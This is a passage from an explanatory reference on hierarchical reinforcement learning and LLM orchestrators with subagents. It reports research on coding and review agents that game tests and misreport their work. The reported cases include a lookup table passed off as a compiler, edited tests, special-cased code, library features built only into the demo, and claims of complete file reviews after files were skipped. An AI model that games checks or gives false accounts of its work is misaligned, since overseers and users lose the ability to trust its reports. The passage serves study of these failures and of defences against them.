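where R is the discounted total of the game's rewards, Rᴵ is the discounted total of the rewards for following the manager, and α is a weight. They drew α at random between 0 and 1 for each training run and clipped every game reward to between −1 and 1.

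In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with lethal traps and very few rewards, the system solved the first room in under 200 epochs of a million steps each and went on to score up to 2,600 points. A network without the hierarchy needed more than 300 epochs to reach 400 points, and then made no progress until about epoch 900. Because this comparison tests the whole architecture, it doesn't show whether the softer rule helped.

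Vezhnevets and colleagues provided a better test of the rule by training a purely feudal version, in which the worker learned only from the reward for following. It beat the other altered versions but did worse than the full system, so some exposure to the task reward helped. The best amount depended on the game. Higher values of α went with higher scores on Gravitar and Amidar, while on other games the best value could be below 1. *Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a later system that adds the environment's reward at every level of its hierarchy.

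### A case where the two rules disagree

Suppose a worker has one move left before a game ends, and the manager has set the direction as east. A coin to the east is worth 0.2, and one to the north is worth 0.7. For simplicity, let the manager's description of the game be the map itself, and measure how closely the worker follows the direction over this one move. Moving east then has a similarity of 1 to the manager's direction, and moving north has a similarity of 0.

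| Move | Game reward R | Reward for following Rᴵ | Strict rule (Rᴵ only) | Soft rule, α = 0.3 | Soft rule, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| North | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The strict rule favours east. The soft rule favours north when α is 0.3 and east when α is 0.8, with the switch at 0.5. In general, a worker under the soft rule disobeys when the task reward it gains is more than α times the reward for following that it loses.

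Disobedience is the better choice here because the manager was wrong and the game is about to end. Suppose instead that the game continues and going east also leads to a key worth 1, which the worker will reach 200 steps later, with all else equal between the two routes. For Montezuma's Revenge, Vezhnevets and colleagues gave the manager a discount factor of 0.999 and the worker one of 0.99. The key therefore adds about 0.82 to the manager's value for going east, bringing it to 1.02, against 0.7 for north. It adds only about 0.13 to the worker's value. With α at 0.3, the worker's total for east is 0.2 + 0.13 + 0.3 = 0.63, which is still below 0.7, so it goes north and misses the key.

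The soft rule therefore helps when the worker has information the manager lacks, and hurts when the manager looks further ahead than the worker. The same trade-off arises when deciding how much weight a subagent should give the overall task. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), language-model agents form an organisation with a CEO and specialists. During training, every agent shares credit for the organisation's total reward, which is the opposite extreme from reward hiding.

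### Matching the two vocabularies

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes hierarchical reinforcement learning as delegation within a single agent. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) compares subagents with options in more detail. It matches an option's initiation set to a statement of the input a subagent needs, the option's policy to the subagent's instructions, and the option's termination condition to a statement of what the subagent must return.

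They also tested whether this way of specifying subtasks helps. On 64 long tasks from the SkillsBench benchmark, a main agent either loaded written instructions into its own context or handed them to a subagent. With the benchmark's original instructions, which rarely stated inputs and outputs, delegating did no better than keeping the work in one context, and sometimes did worse. Delegating did better with step-by-step instructions that stated both. This is direct evidence about orchestrators with subagents, but the new instructions also changed the procedure, so the experiment can't show which change made delegation worthwhile.

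Their match for the termination condition, a statement of what to return, is weaker than the other two because it doesn't determine when a subtask is over. In many systems the subagent's own output determines that. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) includes a survey of how agent frameworks end a run. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, for example, a run ends when the model produces text of the required type and requests no more tools. A subagent can satisfy this rule whether it has finished or given up. Other frameworks can end a run based on an explicit state that the program tracks, which is closer to an option's termination condition.

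A check also differs from a worker's reward because a reward changes what the worker does next time, while a check may affect only the current piece of work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes Puppeteer, a system that trains the orchestrator but keeps the subagents frozen. The subagents can't learn from a failed check, but the orchestrator can learn to choose a different subagent.

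| Reinforcement learning | Language models | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal | Brief | Fairly well. Both specify what the lower level should achieve, though a brief often adds limits and advice on method. |
| Worker reward | Check | Loosely. Both can measure success at the subtask, but a check needn't train the subagent. |
| Termination condition | Completion claim, the subagent's statement that it has finished | Loosely. The condition is a rule about when to stop. The claim is a statement that may be false. |
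| Manager's observation | Report | Very loosely. The manager observes the state, in less detail than the worker. The orchestrator reads the subagent's own account of it. |

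## Subagents that pass the tests without doing the task

A subtask can often end in several ways, some of which leave more work for the rest of the task than others. Dietterich (2000) showed in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* that a worker can learn the best way to finish its own subtask and still make the whole task go worse. A test suite can lead to the same error because every passing program gets the same score.

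### How MAXQ splits a value in two

In MAXQ, a programmer divides a task into subtasks, which can call smaller subtasks in the way a program calls its subroutines. For each subtask, the programmer specifies the states in which it ends, the actions and smaller subtasks it may use, and a pseudo-reward for each possible ending. Dietterich usually set the pseudo-reward to 0 for a successful ending and to a large negative number, such as −100, for any other. The learner then works out how to carry out each subtask, using the equation

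Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

Here i is the subtask in progress, s is the current state, and a is the action or smaller subtask that i might call next. V(a, s) is the reward the learner expects while a runs. C(i, s, a), the completion function, is the reward it expects from the end of a to the end of i.

Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a small grid. Every action gives a reward of −1, and delivering the passenger adds 20. Suppose the taxi is one move from the passenger, who is seven moves from the destination. Fetching the passenger takes a move and a pick-up, so V is −2. Delivery takes seven moves and a put-down, so C is 20 − 8 = 12. The value of fetching the passenger first is therefore −2 + 12 = 10.

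The split saves a lot of learning, since the taxi can learn to fetch passengers without considering where they want to go. Unlike a worker under strict reward hiding, a MAXQ worker also receives the environment's real penalties for its own steps. But its learning leaves out C, the value of everything that happens after it finishes.

### Two doors

Suppose a robot has to leave a room on its way to a goal, and every step gives a reward of -1. Door A is 3 steps away and door B is 5 steps away. The goal is 10 steps past A and 2 steps past B. The programmer defines a subtask, "leave the room", with a pseudo-reward of 0 at either door.

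| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from door to goal | Total steps | Subtask's score | Score with a penalty of 3 on door A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 | 13 | −3 | −6 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 7 | −5 | −5 |

The subtask chooses door A, and the robot walks 13 steps instead of 7. This policy is recursively optimal, meaning each subtask does as well as it can at its own objective, given how the subtasks below it behave. It is not hierarchically optimal, because the same hierarchy allows another policy that would earn more total reward. MAXQ is only guaranteed to find a recursively optimal policy.

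A penalty above 2 on door A corrects the choice from this starting point, but some other starting points need a larger one. A robot 1 step from A and 7 from B should still use B, for a total of 9 steps instead of 11, but it will only do so if the penalty is above 6. A penalty of 8, the difference between the two remaining distances, gives the right choice from every square. A larger penalty also does in this room, because B is never the longer route overall. But in a bigger room, a penalty of 100 would send a robot 1 step from A and 20 from B through door B, for a total of 22 steps instead of 11. To set the penalty correctly, the programmer has to know the remaining distance from each door, which is much of what the robot was supposed to learn.

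Dietterich found the problem in a similar maze and discusses an earlier method that guesses the pseudo-rewards, solves the task, corrects the guesses and solves it again. The method reaches the hierarchical optimum, but it can take as long as solving the task without a hierarchy. In practice he relied on the programmer's judgement, and he warns that it is easy to make mistakes. For example, if the subtask for the second room also counts leaving that room as success, the robot can walk back and forth between the rooms forever. He thinks earlier researchers missed the problem because each of their subtasks had only one possible ending.

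MAXQ does keep the pseudo-reward from distorting the parent's value estimates. It learns two completion functions for each subtask, one with the pseudo-reward and one without. The worker uses the first to choose its actions, and its parent uses the second to estimate the value of calling the worker. In the two-door room, the parent correctly learns that leaving the room leads to a 13-step journey. But it can't select door B unless the programmer has also supplied a version of the subtask that favours B.

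### A test suite as a pseudo-reward

A test suite scores the code a subagent hands over much as a pseudo-reward scores the ending of a subtask. All programs that pass get the same score, and all others get a lower one. In the refund example, a subagent could pass by making the function look up what the customer paid, or by adding a separate rule for each kind of discount in the suite. The separate rules may be quicker to write, but they fail when a customer combines two discounts. A test of combined discounts would penalize them, like the penalty on door A.

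The comparison is limited because the robot had no information about the goal, whereas a subagent can usually read in its brief what the code is for. A subagent that passes the tests without doing the task may therefore have had enough information to do it correctly.

A repair that is too narrow is like leaving the room by door A, because the subagent really did what the tests check. Deliberately gaming the tests is like staying in the room and triggering the door's sensor with a stick. A report that all tests pass is true in both cases.

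### Tests of single features, tests of whole programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much visible tests overstate the quality of an agent's work. Its 30 tasks range from a program of about 1,500 lines that reads a common data format to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each task has a written specification, a visible suite that mostly tests features one at a time, and a held-out suite that tests them in combination. The held-out tests add no new requirements, and a reference program passes both suites. The paper calculates the overstatement as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

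Zhao and colleagues tested single agents, not an orchestrator with subagents. They ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source coding agent OpenCode with several other models. A search program had each agent improve its code over many rounds.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the held-out ones. Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search method. Weaker models had larger gaps. In the worst runs, the gap also grew with program size. Its 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, though the trend was loose (R² = 0.21).

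Most of the failures looked like the two-door problem. In one run, an agent building a database wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. The database passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the grouping code couldn't find columns that the joining code had brought in. Writing separate code was the quickest way to pass the visible tests, but it was a poor starting point for a working database.

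Codex exploited the tests much more clearly when asked to write a compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

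Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program chose the table instead because it ranked candidates by their visible scores. The upper level was judging the work by the worker's own pseudo-reward, an error that MAXQ's second completion function prevents. An orchestrator makes the same mistake when it accepts code because the code passes the test suite.

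Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap", which is too strong a name because they found that deliberate exploits were rare, and they say the database agent wasn't deliberately gaming anything. Some of the gap probably comes from the agents being unable to do the work. When they added tests of combined features to the visible suites, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work once the tests required it. That task has only 11 held-out tests, though, so each is worth about nine points. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed.

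Even a project supervised by a human can miss the same faults as its tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, and the project used a GCC suite of more than 900 test programs as its guide. The compiler passes that whole suite. On the SpecBench task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of its roughly 50 held-out failures were on invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The GCC suite checks only valid programs, so it could not reveal this fault. The 83.3% score may overstate how well the compiler handles unfamiliar tests, since 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the same GCC suite.

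### The library that the tests never reached

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, found a stranger result with fair tests. They gave GitHub's Copilot coding agent a working data table, a web component that lets users sort rows and resize columns. The agent had to rebuild it in another programming framework as a library that other developers could use in their own applications. A suite of 222 tests compared the new table's behaviour with the original's. Ma and colleagues ran the agent 18 times, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5, each time as a single agent.

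Tests of this kind need a web page to act on, so they ran against a small demo application that used the library. Some agents had no access to the tests, while others could run them and see each test's name and result but not its code. Half of the agents with access also received a warning to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

Ma and colleagues then checked whether the library handled four table features (selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation). The figure after each score is the number of these features that the agent had built into the demo instead.

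| Access to the tests | Claude Opus 4.7: tests passed (parts bypassing the library) | GPT-5.5: tests passed (parts bypassing the library) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 177 (0), 165 (0), 189 (0) | 148 (0), 166 (0), 173 (0) |
| Access with the warning | 222 (0), 222 (0), 222 (0) | 221 (3), 222 (3), 161 (0) |
| Access without the warning | 222 (0), 222 (1), 222 (3) | 222 (3), 221 (4), 221 (3) |

The agents built real but unfinished libraries without the tests. When they had the tests, they scored almost perfectly, but in seven of twelve runs at least one part of the table worked only in the demo. The library either lacked that part or contained an unused copy of it. The one GPT-5.5 agent that scored 161 had access to the test suite but never ran it, and it built a real library.

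To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's resizing code in two of the finished projects. All 29 resizing tests still passed in a GPT-5.5 project, but 12 failed in a Claude project that actually used its library.

They argue that this isn't cheating, because the tests were correct and a proper library would have passed them all. By the definition used here, though, it is test gaming, because the tests were meant to measure the library and the agents passed them without one. The instructions had also asked for reusable parts and ruled out a single demo, so the intended task was clear. The study shows that this can happen with current commercial agents, but three runs per cell give little evidence of how often it does.

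### Tests that no honest program can pass

Held-out tests can show that something is missing from a program, but not whether the agent cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solves this by using tests that agents can't pass honestly. It takes 103 hard programming-contest problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software from another benchmark, SWE-bench, and changes their tests to contradict the specifications. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong answer, such as 3 where the specification implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests expect two different answers to the same question. The main instructions tell agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is flawed, so any pass counts as cheating.

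Each of the eight models tested worked alone. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting ones, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50%, and OpenAI's o3 49%. Cheating rates were much lower on the contest problems, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models mostly edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks. In one case, GPT-5 created an error code that counted as equal to any text, so that two contradictory tests both passed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once wrote a function that counted how often the test had called it and gave a different answer the second time.

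These rates describe what agents do when they can't succeed honestly, so they don't predict how often an agent will cheat on an ordinary task. An orchestrator can still unknowingly assign an impossible task. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that tests from real projects are sometimes too strict because their authors wrote them to confirm one specific change.

More recent models still cheat, though the rates vary greatly. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three single agents on impossible contest problems in November 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. Sonnet cheated only on the one-off problems, at a rate of 43%. Ghosh's set-up differed from the original, so these figures may not be comparable with GPT-5's 2.9%.

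Every cheat Ghosh found was a special case in the code, written to fit the faulty test. In 16 of 55 cheats, the agent wrote the special case into its first version, before running any test, so cheating wasn't always a last resort. A run of failures beforehand didn't predict cheating either. Zhong and colleagues did find that allowing several submissions increased cheating, but only from 33% to 38% on average.

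Agents also take shortcuts on problems they could solve honestly. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that on hard coding problems, leading models tend to obtain the answer instead of working it out. METR, which evaluates AI systems, mentions in its *Research Update* several runs in which an agent found the original developer's solution online. METR excluded those runs from its results.

### Hiding and locking the tests

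The simplest remedy is to hide the tests from the agent. When Zhong and colleagues did this, cheating fell to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored that performance. Read-only access worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it can't prevent special-casing. None of the cheats in Ghosh's main study left an edited test behind, so read-only access would probably have prevented none of them.

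A sensible compromise is to give the subagent a read-only test suite and keep a second one for the orchestrator to run at the end, but someone has to write the second suite. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes AgentCoder, a system that gives test design to a separate agent, but warns that the answers a model writes into its tests can be wrong. Asking the subagent to test more may not help. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), a study of 5,000 runs, encouraging or discouraging new test files made no statistically significant difference to how many problems the agents solved.

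Hidden tests also lose much of their value if the orchestrator sends the results back after each attempt, because the subagent can then fit its code to them. The agents that rebuilt the data table never saw the test code and needed only the tests' names and results.

Hidden tests also cannot measure qualities that nobody wrote a test for. In METR's 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed hidden tests on 38% of attempts at 18 real programming tasks. METR then reviewed 15 of its contributions by hand, including four that had passed. None was ready to use, mostly because of missing tests, poor documentation or untidy code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, but the tests would miss the same faults in a newer one.

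### Reading the code

Human reviewers catch many problems that tests miss. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) estimates that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI contributions that pass SWE-bench's tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. A rejection isn't evidence that the agent gamed the tests. METR also points out that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would.

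An orchestrator would normally have another model review the subagent's work. How often the reviewer catches cheating seems to depend on the size of the job. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models read the transcripts of cheating runs, the reviewers caught 86–89% of cheats on contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where the code spans many files. One agent persuaded its reviewer that an incorrect change was there for "backward compatibility".

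Ghosh's reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest passes. Fixed rules, such as a search for test values copied into the code, caught only 27 cheats. The cheats were small, openly written special cases, and every agent that had cheated admitted it when asked for a final report, so the result doesn't show that the reviewer would do as well on a large project.

For large projects, the check that Ma and colleagues used on the library looks more promising. An orchestrator can disable the part it asked for and run the test suite again. If everything still passes, the tests aren't measuring whether that part works. The orchestrator doesn't have to judge the agent's motives or style, but it does have to know which part of the code should produce the tested behaviour.

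Having an agent review its own work is less reliable. Zhao and colleagues append to their paper an earlier study of agents that speed up programs for graphics chips, in which 78.5% of attempts improved the test score without improving real performance. This share fell to 61.5% when the agent had a 15% chance after each step of reviewing its work for signs of gaming. But chances of 10% and 20% did not help, so the benefit at 15% may be luck. On a second benchmark, reviewing after every improvement in the score raised the share of attempts with no real performance gain behind their higher scores from 44.1% to 64.8%.

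Catching a cheat also doesn't stop other agents from copying it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied teams of equal agents, without an orchestrator, on problems with one faulty test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat in the shared record, where it was nearly always labeled "rejected". Even when rejected, the cheat gave them a working method, so an orchestrator that rejects a gamed solution should probably keep it out of the next subagent's brief.

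### Permission to say that a test is wrong

The easiest remedies are changes to the brief. Zhong and colleagues gave agents a way to stop and flag a faulty task for a human. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on ordinary tasks. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

The wording of the prompt also affects how often models cheat. On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt, but only 1% under a strict one with instructions to stop, explain the flaw and not fit its code to the tests. o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the same strict prompt. On SWE-bench, a similar change lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%, so careful wording seems to help less on larger tasks.

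Ghosh greatly reduced cheating by adding single sentences to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 problems under the basic prompt. It cheated on 8 when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, 6 when told that a person would review the work, and 1 when told not to special-case the tests. Its success on ordinary problems didn't change measurably.

A careless sentence can have the opposite effect. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated in teams with no earlier work to copy. An orchestrator might easily include such a sentence in a brief because it sounds like a harmless description of the process.

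Language models evidently respond to the instructions in a brief as well as to the score. Cheating still earned a pass in all these experiments, yet many agents stopped doing it when the instructions changed. The two-door room can't explain this, because a MAXQ worker would treat flagging a faulty test as just another ending and would choose it only if its pseudo-reward were higher than the one for passing.

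A subagent that is allowed to reject tests may reject a correct one. The orchestrator then has to decide whether the test is correct, and it may also get that wrong. For the refund function, the orchestrator could ask the subagent to name the test, quote the line of the specification that the test contradicts, and leave both the test and the disputed behaviour unchanged until the orchestrator replies.

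## Subagents that report success falsely

A subagent can falsely report success in one sentence, and in many systems that report ends the subtask. Gaming a test suite takes more work, because the subagent still has to write code that passes.

### Who decides that a subtask is finished

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a subtask usually ends when the state meets a rule, such as an option's termination condition. The h-DQN system, which Kulkarni and colleagues described in 2016, has two levels of neural networks that estimate Q values and a separate internal critic that judges success. The upper network chooses a goal, such as reaching the key in Montezuma's Revenge, and the lower network chooses the moves. After each move, the critic checks the state and gives the lower network a pseudo-reward of 1 if the character has reached the key and 0 if it hasn't. Once the character reaches the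 key, the upper network chooses another goal.

The lower network can fail to reach the key, but it has no way to claim that it succeeded. A subagent can falsely claim success because it ends its work with a message describing how the work went.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, express the problem as an inequality:

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Here g is the goal, R is the agent's final report, and τ is the full record of states, actions and observations. Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The inequality therefore holds only when the task looks successful from the report but unsuccessful from the record. They call this deception, but the formula doesn't include intent, and it matches what this reference calls false success. In h-DQN, the critic evaluates the state directly, so there is no R.

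An orchestrator could use an arrangement from hierarchical reinforcement learning for the refund function. A program would run the test suite after every edit and end the subtask when all the tests passed, regardless of what the subagent reported. The subagent could still write code that passed the tests without working correctly, but it would gain nothing by claiming that two failing tests had passed.

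Rules of this kind are hard to write for open-ended work. Kulkarni and colleagues needed a program to locate objects on the screen before their critic could detect whether the character had reached one. No comparable program can decide whether an agent has reviewed 240 mathematical proofs properly. A report can also include information that a termination condition can't, such as why a repair failed or a suspicion that a test is wrong. For much of what orchestrators delegate, a report is the only practical way to learn the outcome.

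### Reviews that skip files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measures how accurately agents describe their work on long tasks that they could have finished. In each of the five scenarios in its test suite, OverclaimBench, an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page summary. The researchers planted defects in the files to see whether skipping files had consequences.

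| Scenario | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Infrastructure review | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Release check for a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request checks permission only for the first account |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
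| Planning from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own coding tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The requests were neutral and asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review. This mostly measures one agent reporting to a human user, although agents could use subagents and some often did.

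Smyth and colleagues calculated coverage from the logs. For each file, they listed the lines that appeared in no other file. A file counted as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in a tool's output, even if only in a list of search results. A filename alone didn't count. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's final answer with the list of untouched files.

| What happened | Runs | Share of runs |
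|---|---|---|
| The agent touched every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| It skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| It skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| It skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

The agents therefore left 67.9% of the reviews incomplete, and 80.4% of these were misleading because the agent either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The models also misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 admitted the gap in 25 of its incomplete reviews and falsely claimed that the other 36 were complete. Grok-4.6 made only 8 false claims but left 54 gaps unmentioned.

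The agents skipped files even though the largest collection would have filled only 76% of the smallest model's context window. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects they could have found, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. The difference comes from how much the agents read, not from what they claimed. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had entered their context, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, 76.8%, but they warned their users.

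Even the 32.1% figure makes the runs look more thorough than they were, because 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the distinctive lines. A model can also open a file and then give a false account of it, which a log of opened files wouldn't reveal. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, some runs restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, approved the proof and claimed to have checked it line by line.

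These rates shouldn't be applied to agents in general. Smyth and colleagues built large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. The results are still good evidence that current models overclaim on long, tedious but possible work without any pressure to do so.

### What delegation changed

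Smyth and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on orchestrators. They gave six Claude and GPT models the same five scenarios with one added instruction that either required or prohibited subagents. They ran each combination of model, scenario and instruction 20 times, for 1,200 runs in all.

| | Subagents prohibited (600 runs) | Subagents required (600 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
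| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| – claimed to be complete | 207 | 98 |
| – gap not mentioned | 69 | 85 |
| – gap admitted | 66 | 12 |
| Share of incomplete reviews that misled | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation improved the work and reduced the number of misleading reviews from 276 to 183, because far fewer reviews were incomplete. But the number of admitted gaps also fell sharply. Nearly all of that fall came from the Claude models, which admitted 56 gaps when working alone and 10 when they had subagents. The GPT models rarely admitted a gap in either condition.

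A user who reads a summary with no admitted gap is still better off with delegation. With subagents, 405 of 588 such summaries (69%) came from runs that touched every file, compared with 258 of 534 (48%) without subagents. But the user loses the warning that a review is incomplete, because incomplete reviews from an orchestrator almost never included one.

One likely reason is that an agent working alone has a record in its context of what it opened, while an orchestrator has only its subagents' reports and might not know that a subagent skipped something. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges, in its system card for Claude Opus 5, that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Another possibility is that delegation mostly eliminated the large, obvious gaps, which are the easiest to admit, and left the small ones.

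The experiment can't settle this because it graded only the orchestrator's final answer, not the subagents' reports, and counted everything the orchestrator and subagents had read as one total. A false claim could have started with a subagent that misreported its share of the reading, or with an orchestrator that described accurate partial reports as a full review.

### False claims in ordinary work

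In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They gathered cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 of these claims into eleven subtypes.

| Category | Share of claims | Subtypes |
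|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Wrong quantities 3.2%; wrong account of actions 3.8%; wrong check results 6.2% |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Wrong source 0.9%; wrong object 3.8%; wrong version 3.5% |
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Overstated completeness 32.4%; conditions not handled 20.9%; an intermediate result treated as proof 16.5% |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Unsupported causes 7.4%; incorrect technical rules 5.0% |

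The categories add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one.

Many of the false claims accompanied real work. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and wrote "Done." It had pushed to the wrong branch, so the changes never reached the pull request the user was waiting for. In another, an agent reported that production was healthy after a fix, but its health check had tested the previous version. An orchestrator that requested evidence would have received real test results or a real health check, neither of which showed that the agent's claim was true.

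One false explanation seems to have originated with the delegating agent rather than its subagent. The agent was repairing an audio program, and the subagent suggested, with suitable caution, that one component might not be receiving sound. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that the component produced a stream with no audio data, although nothing in the record had isolated that component as the cause.

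These cases include only false claims that a user noticed, so they don't show how common such claims are. Yang and colleagues estimated that separately by checking a random sample of 435 reports against the work that preceded them. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. Most of this evidence concerns single agents reporting to developers.

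When users challenged a false claim, correcting it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity (median 5.6 minutes). Yang and colleagues also built a detector, based on GPT-6 Astra, that uses their categories to compare a report with the record. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, while the same model caught 60% when simply asked whether it could find any.

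A separate review of 8,600 coding sessions from SWE-chat and the reviewers' own work found severe misrepresentations of success in only 1.8%. A false claim counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as an untested change going live. In the worst example, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a decision for each one and saved these decisions in a file whose contents later agents would treat as settled. It continued until the user asked where the answers had come from.

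False reports of success were much more common in browser tasks. One researcher tested two fairly small models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, on four web page tasks, running each model 20 times per task. A program checked the final page against a condition that the agent never saw. In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent falsely reported success, and it never reported failure in any run.

| Task | False successes, Mistral Small | False successes, gpt-oss-120b |
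|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Create a set number of page elements | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Operate controls that appear and disappear | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Delete items until one is left | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Under these conditions, a claim of success carried no information about whether the task had succeeded, because the agents made it either way. (Five of Mistral Small's runs on the deletion task ran out of steps before it claimed anything.)

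When the researcher instead cut off Mistral Small's session halfway through a login, the model noticed that the login page had returned and reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs. The researcher thinks agents report obvious failures and miss subtle ones. Results from an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, fit that explanation. In 34 of 89 runs, it logged in, correctly took the "Logout" link as proof of success, and then clicked it. When the "Login" link reappeared, the model could cite that as proof instead. These are one person's results on small models, and nobody has replicated them.

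### Why the rates differ

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives an even lower figure. An automated classifier flagged 0.18% of the model's training episodes because the model's account of its work clearly contradicted what it had done.

| Evidence | Unit | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | A long file review | Skipping files without admitting it | 54.6% of all runs, 80.4% of incomplete ones |
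| Yang and colleagues | One report from a real session | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37.2% |
| Review of 8,600 sessions | A whole real session | A severe misrepresentation | 1.8% |
| Browser test | A short web task | A claim of success that the page contradicts | 56.9% |
| Anthropic | A training episode | A clear-cut contradiction | 0.18% |

Part of the difference comes from how the figures are calculated. Smyth and colleagues' headline figure of 80.4% excludes every agent that touched all the files. Including those agents lowers it to 54.6%, and not counting silence about a gap lowers it further, to 35.9%.

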